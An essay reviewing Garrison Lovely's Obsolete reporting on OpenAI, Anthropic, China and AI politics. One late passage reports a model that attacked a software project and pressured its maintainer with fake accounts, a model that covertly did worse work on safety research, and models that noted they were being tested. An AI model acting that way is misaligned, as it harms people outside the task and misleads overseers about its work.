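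Lovely also scored the predictions he had made in May. He had been right that the caps would be removed and that investors wouldn't demand their $26.6 billion back. He marked himself wrong for expecting the nonprofit to get only tens of billions.

Lovely's headline was gloomier than his reporting, in which he called the governance terms "a relative win". Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and judged the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI had dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from oversight after prompting from the two attorneys general. Lovely wrote that it had always been hard to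 imagine any outcome except OpenAI and its investors getting what they wanted. They got most of it, but two elected officials won terms that OpenAI hadn't offered at the start, which is a better result for public pressure than he acknowledged.

Only Musk's lawsuit could still have upset the deal. In May 2026, a jury rejected it after two hours of deliberation because Musk had filed too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Legal experts had told Lovely that OpenAI shouldn't be allowed to restructure without proving that this would advance its mission. The jury never reached the merits, so its verdict doesn't settle whether the experts were right.

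### Anthropic

OpenAI is an easy target for a writer with Lovely's views, but Anthropic is harder to criticize because its founders were safety-minded researchers who had lost faith in Altman, and many people who worry about catastrophe want the company to succeed.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under it, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a bioweapon, and applies stricter protections at each "AI Safety Level", or ASL. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept that promise.

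An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic contacted him again to say that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the story, along with his reply that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy still lacked. He also clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF on its website. A reader of the forum version of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that Anthropic might not have technically broken a commitment, because it had said it was using the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and hadn't determined that the model needed them.

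The accusation had shrunk quite a bit by then, but Anthropic had still made a specific promise, dropped part of it before it came due, and explained this where few people would look. Nobody outside the company could penalise it for this. Lovely found a similar problem with the trust that is supposed to hold Anthropic to account. The trust was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

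Anthropic has since amended the core safety principle of its policy amid growing competition, as Lovely had warned. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety". Lovely had judged Anthropic by its own promises, but Khlaaf thinks the policy was wrong from the beginning because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots can do now.

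Two months later, Lovely covered a threat to the company's existence in Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries was not. He then let authors sue Anthropic as a class. His *Order on Class Certification* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's conduct as "Napster-style downloading".

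Lovely calculated what this could cost Anthropic. The pirate libraries held at least five million books. If two-fifths of them qualified for damages and a jury awarded the legal minimum of $750 each, Anthropic would owe $1.5 billion. The legal maximum of $150,000 each for five million books would be $750 billion. He wrote that no jury would award that, that judges often cut such sums drastically, and that Anthropic's lawyers had an incentive to exaggerate the danger. Anthropic told him that it "respectfully disagrees" with the ruling and was exploring ways to have a higher court review it.

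Lovely also credited Anthropic with spending millions to buy and scan used books, a step no competitor had publicly matched. But he quoted its staff celebrating a new copy of a pirate library ("zlibrary my beloved"), and he discussed the lawsuit alongside a leaked memo in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company would now seek money from Gulf states. Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators but thought the company couldn't turn the money down. The memo illustrates Lovely's claim that competition wears down good intentions.

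Lovely complained that the general press had barely noticed the risk to Anthropic. *Fortune* covered it within days in Nolan's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages* (2025), which used the same phrase from a law professor that Lovely had put in his headline. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. This matched Lovely's low estimate by coincidence, since the final list had about 482,000 books, roughly a quarter of the number he had assumed, and the price per book was about four times his figure. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that an appeal by a class member could still delay payments, and that three law firms had filed two appeals over fees.

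These posts are better evidence of Obsolete's independence than the promise on its About page. One reader commented on the lawsuit story that "we really need Anthropic to be fine", and an AI safety funder could easily feel the same way.

### China

Amodei and Altman have both argued that democracies must beat China to very powerful AI. In the Brundage story, Obsolete predicted that attitudes to China would be the next big dividing line in the AI debate. Brundage favoured cooperation because he thought a race would encourage companies to cut corners and might make an attack on Taiwan more likely.

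A month later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence and described what he found in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In 793 pages with 344 endnotes, he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. Nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim, and Helberg didn't reply to Lovely.

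Lovely also looked at China's public statements. A 2017 government plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the industry's size was only a little above a current market forecast for China. That looks like ordinary industrial policy rather than a plan to build a machine that would overturn the global balance of power. He also found basic mistakes in the commission's report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a "model".

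He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American hawks claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

The comparison only works if the claim about China is also false, and a reader on the forums where Lovely reposts his work objected that he hadn't shown this. The reader argued that a public plan from 2017 gave almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intended in late 2024, after nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI. The reader doubted that China was racing yet, but also thought that picking at technical errors was a distraction. Lovely agreed that the 2017 plan wasn't the best guide. But he replied that the commission's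 failure to find any evidence was fairly convincing evidence, and that a body proposing an arms race should have had someone competent read the draft.

Lovely's reply on the evidence isn't very convincing. A lack of evidence is informative only if someone looked for it, and Lovely himself complained that the report had remarkably little analysis of China's intentions. He did show that the commission had made an extraordinary recommendation without supporting it, which was his original point and justified the post. Chinese companies are clearly competing hard now, but that doesn't show whether Beijing was racing to AGI in 2024.

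The most useful contribution was a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known among rationalists, which Lovely added to the post in full. Gwern reported that Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, had found no interest in an AI arms race among the officials and investors he met in China. Gwern then asked what America would do if it reached AGI a year ahead. China would see that AGI was possible and start racing in earnest, and the United States would have a year to either take drastic action or do little. This argument is stronger than Lovely's because it holds whatever China currently intends.

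### How Lovely works

Lovely usually begins by asking who stands to gain or lose money. This worked best with OpenAI, where he learned more from the investors' demands than from the company's announcements. It worked less well with SB 1047, since it gave him no way to foresee Musk's support.

Lovely's reporting is strongest when he works from documents. Much of what is original in these stories comes from reading a long text that other reporters had skimmed, or from obtaining one they hadn't seen. He can then show that a claim is unsupported or that a promise has changed. Documents are less useful for learning what people privately think, and most of his weaker passages are attempts to do that.

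Obsolete mixes news and opinion more than a newspaper would. Lovely asks companies for comment, prints their answers, discloses his conflicts of interest and often has an editor, but he also tells readers what he thinks should happen, sometimes in the next paragraph. The SB 1047 post quotes the "capitalism versus humanity" ending of his *Jacobin* essay. Because he is open about his views, readers can take them into account.

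He also reposts many of the stories in full on the EA Forum and LessWrong, the main rationalist discussion site. Readers there know the technical material well, and they challenged details of the Anthropic story that most people would have missed. Most of them already think that AGI is coming and could be catastrophic, so they are much less likely to question those claims. The left-wing readers who would question them are more likely to find Lovely in *Jacobin* or *The Nation*.

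## Where critics on the left and in AI safety disagree

Lovely's critics on the left mostly distrust the people who warn about AI or doubt that the technology can do what they say, while his critics in AI safety usually accept the danger but doubt that capitalism causes it. His newest claim, that the public can stop the industry, is hard for either group to accept.

### Who benefits from talk of extinction

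Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Lovely that talk of existential risk is "really a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action on AI's present harms.

The details of regulation partly support her. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained by then. Myers West called this sort of threshold a "massive carveout" because it left out every product people were using. Altman, shortly before his board fired him, said that current models were fine and that heavy regulation could probably wait a couple of generations. A company can easily support strict rules for models it hasn't built while selling the ones it has. Deborah Raji suspected that if tech giants had to be the bad guy, they would prefer the harm to be abstract and far off.

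Lovely thought Raji's theory was much more plausible than the idea that companies want people to think their products could kill everyone. He found that most of the nearly 700 people who signed the 2023 open letter calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority were academics. Only one signatory ran a publicly traded company, and he was a major funder of AI safety. No Meta executives signed, nor did anyone from Amazon, Apple or IBM. Ajeya Cotra told him that worrying about extinction is "a very anti-industry belief", because if companies are building something that will kill us, the law should restrict them.

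The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks, because Altman and the heads of other top AI labs signed too, and they had the most to gain from a belief that their products were extraordinarily powerful. Lovely later conceded to Robinson that there was "some truth" in the charge that executives use extinction to hype their products or delay regulation. But he noted that Altman had talked about the danger less as he got closer to power and profit. By November 2023, Altman expected "the best world ever". It would be odd for him to talk about extinction less if it was good marketing, although he may no longer have needed it.

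There is also some evidence on whether worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Lovely described research in which people who read arguments about extinction became more worried about it and no less worried about present harms. News coverage of AI bias has also grown since ChatGPT, though coverage of existential risk has grown more. Lovely acknowledged the objection that Congress has only so much time. Answering it would require checking whether legislators who take up extinction then neglect bills on discrimination or surveillance, which a survey can't show.

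In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks is not an ally of Myers West, and said in 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

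Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so Sacks's suspicion has some basis. But a power to block training would fall mainly on the companies at the frontier, including Amodei's own, which makes the plan quite different from a rule that exempts everything on sale. The real test will be whether AI companies support a bill with penalties when Congress writes one. Most of the industry opposed California's SB 1047.

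### How capable the technology is

Some critics on the left question whether AI works. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, argued with her coauthors in the "stochastic parrots" paper that language models stitch words together "without any reference to meaning". Cory Doctorow, the novelist and technology activist, is more interested in who profits. He writes that what matters about a technology is "who it does it for, and who it does it to." According to Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), Doctorow wants to pop the AI bubble and thinks most current uses of AI turn people into "reverse centaurs", who serve a machine instead of being helped by one. This suits bosses who want to cut labor costs and tech firms that want more investment.

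Lovely would agree with much of that, but people who expect the AI bubble to burst have little reason to plan for a machine that replaces everyone.

The technical case for a bubble came largely from people with no particular connection to the left. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", according to which language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, replied in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he made the same case again in Fortune in 2025. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that returns from bigger models had diminished after GPT-4, and that companies had therefore turned to refining finished models for particular tasks, which brought narrower improvements.

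Lovely took this seriously. In November 2024, in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, he covered reports that OpenAI's next big model had disappointed its makers, and he noted that in June he had predicted a smaller jump. He thought o1, an OpenAI model that spends longer "thinking" before it answers, might offer another way forward. But OpenAI's chart of o1's scores, which rose steadily with more thinking, had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal gain took several times as much computing as the one before. Lovely expected the first AI systems capable of advanced scientific research to cost more than human researchers. He still wouldn't bet against further progress, though he expected it to be slower.

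GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*. Several major publications asked whether AI had stalled. Lovely answered in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that they were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Some of the tests they relied on also left little room for improvement. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on a popular test of general knowledge, so no successor could match its gain over earlier models. On a harder test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

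His best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. The figure was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Lovely conceded a "relative slowdown" because the figure grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The concession was unnecessary, because the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell from about 6.7 months to about 6.1. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also found that GPT-5 fitted METR's existing trend.

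Events since then have settled this part of the dispute in Lovely's favour, and if anything, Lovely was too cautious in 2024. AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI two months later. It's very hard to explain these results as stitching words together without meaning.

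At least some of the left has also come to accept that AI is capable. Christopher Webb opens his Jacobin review of Lovely's book with a friend, a software engineer, who has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude solves in minutes problems that have stumped the team, and the friend no longer feels like an authority at work. Webb takes Claude's ability for granted and worries about the friend.

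Doctorow's kind of scepticism has held up better, because a machine can be very capable without being worth what investors paid for it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't keep pace. Lovely predicts that AI could replace human labor altogether. Employment and output figures, unlike a solved mathematics problem, can confirm that, but they may take years to do so.

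Lovely thinks that many people on the left dislike Musk and Altman and let this affect how they judge the technology. He told Complex Systems that people should separate whether AI is good for the world from whether it works. His host, the software writer Patrick McKenzie, added that it makes no sense to demand regulation of something while refusing to learn about it.

### Whether capitalism is to blame

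Lovely got a different criticism when he shared "Can Humanity Survive AI?" on the EA Forum. One reader liked the article but objected to its framing of "capitalism versus humanity". The reader wrote that the Soviet Union wasn't capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. The reader also cited Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons facility in 1979, as examples of Soviet carelessness. China is probably the second most capable country in AI. Its AI industry largely follows the state's priorities, and its government wants AI for security and growth regardless of who owns the companies.

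Another commenter replied that we should still expect capitalism to speed up AI. Building AI takes enormous quantities of computer chips, and private owners buy them because they will keep the profits. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of the economy on chips, but the officials in charge would personally gain little more than anyone else. The commenter mostly counted this in capitalism's favour, but admitted that someone who fears rapid progress could use the same argument for restraining capitalism. The first reader agreed that capitalism speeds up AI, but thought the difference was too small to make capitalism the main way to look at existential risk.

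Lovely joined in, saying that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to him about socialist societies. Lovely said he had meant to describe the world as it is, not predict what another system would do. But he found it interesting that the leading labs were all corporations. A firm wants profit, and replacing its workers is a very good way to get it. A government also wants stability and popular support, which AGI might destroy even as it brought growth and military power. He added that existential risk is an externality, a harm that falls on outsiders. He thought governments were more likely to pay to reduce such risks, and firms to pass them on.

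I doubt the last argument. Sverdlovsk is a good counterexample, since the Soviet government falsely blamed tainted meat for years. A state pays attention to harm mainly when the victims can punish it, and people abroad usually can't. Lovely's argument about speed is stronger. He wrote in Obsolete that the cost of a frontier model was a "rounding error" for the largest governments, yet companies are building them. If racing is what makes AI dangerous, a system that makes people race sooner deserves a good part of the blame.

 

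By late 2024 he had moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. He told Robinson that capitalist competition had driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper driver was "just competition in general", which gets scarier between countries. He still had a good example of commercial competition in OpenAI. In 2023, the company gave a new team four years to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had. The team reportedly never got that computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team within about a year. One of its leaders complained when leaving that safety had taken a back seat to products.

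If competition in general is the problem, nationalising the labs would end the race for customers but might intensify the race between states. A proper comparison would require a government project at the frontier, and none exists. For now, the best available evidence is probably how much care Chinese developers take under heavier state direction.

Readers also questioned the essay's comparison between capitalism and AI. Lovely wrote that superhuman agents "ruthlessly optimize for a reward at the expense of anything else". One commenter replied that Lovely needed to argue for this claim, because language models seemed to accept correction more or less by default, and companies had little reason to build ruthless agents that would predictably hurt them. Lovely didn't answer on the forum.

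Models in 2026 don't fit either description well. They mostly do what people ask, but in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a model that attacked a real software project during a test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, which does look ruthless. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) described a model that did worse work on some safety research without admitting it, apparently in part because it had ethical doubts. A ruthless optimizer wouldn't have such doubts, and a model that accepted correction by default wouldn't have hidden them.

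The commenter was right that claims of ruthlessness need evidence, but the belief that models are safe by default looks weaker now than it did then. It is unclear whether such behaviour fades as models improve. The institute found that newer models from the same company attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

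### The Nuclear Freeze and stopping AI

In 2024, Lovely was more pessimistic than Robinson about international agreements, telling him that a deal between the United States and China was "utopian in some sense". Robinson objected that Americans had made arms control agreements with the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, and that even Ronald Reagan saw the need for them. Lovely replied that by the end of the Cold War both sides believed nobody could win a nuclear war. A government that expects to control a superintelligence may think it can win, and will agree to stop only if it fears losing control too.

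By April 2026, Lovely had come to accept Robinson's example, and told readers of Obsolete that the Nuclear Freeze movement "got Reagan to about-face on arms control".

The movement began in 1980 with a demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters took it to New England town meetings and then to state ballots, and won most of the votes. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected the idea.

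Reagan opposed the freeze and was building up American forces at the time. By early 1984 he was calling for dialogue, and in 1985 he and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Two years later they agreed to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

Lovely's summary gives the nuclear freeze movement too much credit. Gorbachev made concessions that no American protester could have won, and Reagan was himself horrified by nuclear war. The protests probably made negotiation more attractive to a president facing re-election, which is a real achievement, but the movement never got the freeze it wanted. It is a precedent for pushing a hostile government into talks, whereas Lovely wants a whole industry to stop.

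AI is also harder to stop than the nuclear arms race was. Arms makers sold missiles to governments, which could cancel the order, while AI companies have more than a billion users and investors who expect a return. The superpowers had roughly equal arsenals, so neither would lose much by stopping, whereas a freeze on AI now would leave China slightly behind. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what is being trained in a data centre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that AGI could kill everyone, told Lovely that the answer was to put all AI hardware in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. That might work, but it is much more intrusive than anything the Freeze asked for.

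AI has scrambled the usual political sides, which gives Lovely an advantage. Webb notes in Jacobin that Musk has sided with a big labor union against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen, and that Steve Bannon has agreed with Barack Obama's national security adviser. Webb also says that Lovely writes about obsolescence from a "bird's-eye view" rather than through workers' eyes. That's a reasonable way to write about political economy, but the Freeze grew out of local meetings, and a similar movement would need people who see how the argument applies to their own jobs.

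Lovely said on Complex Systems that society should have more AI tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but that the AGI industry should have to win the public's consent and prove its machine safe before building it. McKenzie doubted that turning AI off was still possible and warned of what society would lose, comparing it with the retreat from nuclear power after a few accidents. He also pointed out that a tool for modeling proteins could help someone make a biological weapon.

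Lovely's distinction between general-purpose and specialised AI is also getting harder to draw. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, a task previously done by specialised systems. A ban on general-purpose models would now stop some of the science he wants to keep.

Amodei's proposals are much more modest than Lovely's. He opposes a general pause and suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to what Lovely wants. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It hasn't passed. Reason objected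 in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

An American law would not bind China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration was also only words at first. It mattered because both governments then gave up weapons they had already paid for. Neither the United States nor China has yet offered to give up anything comparable in AI.
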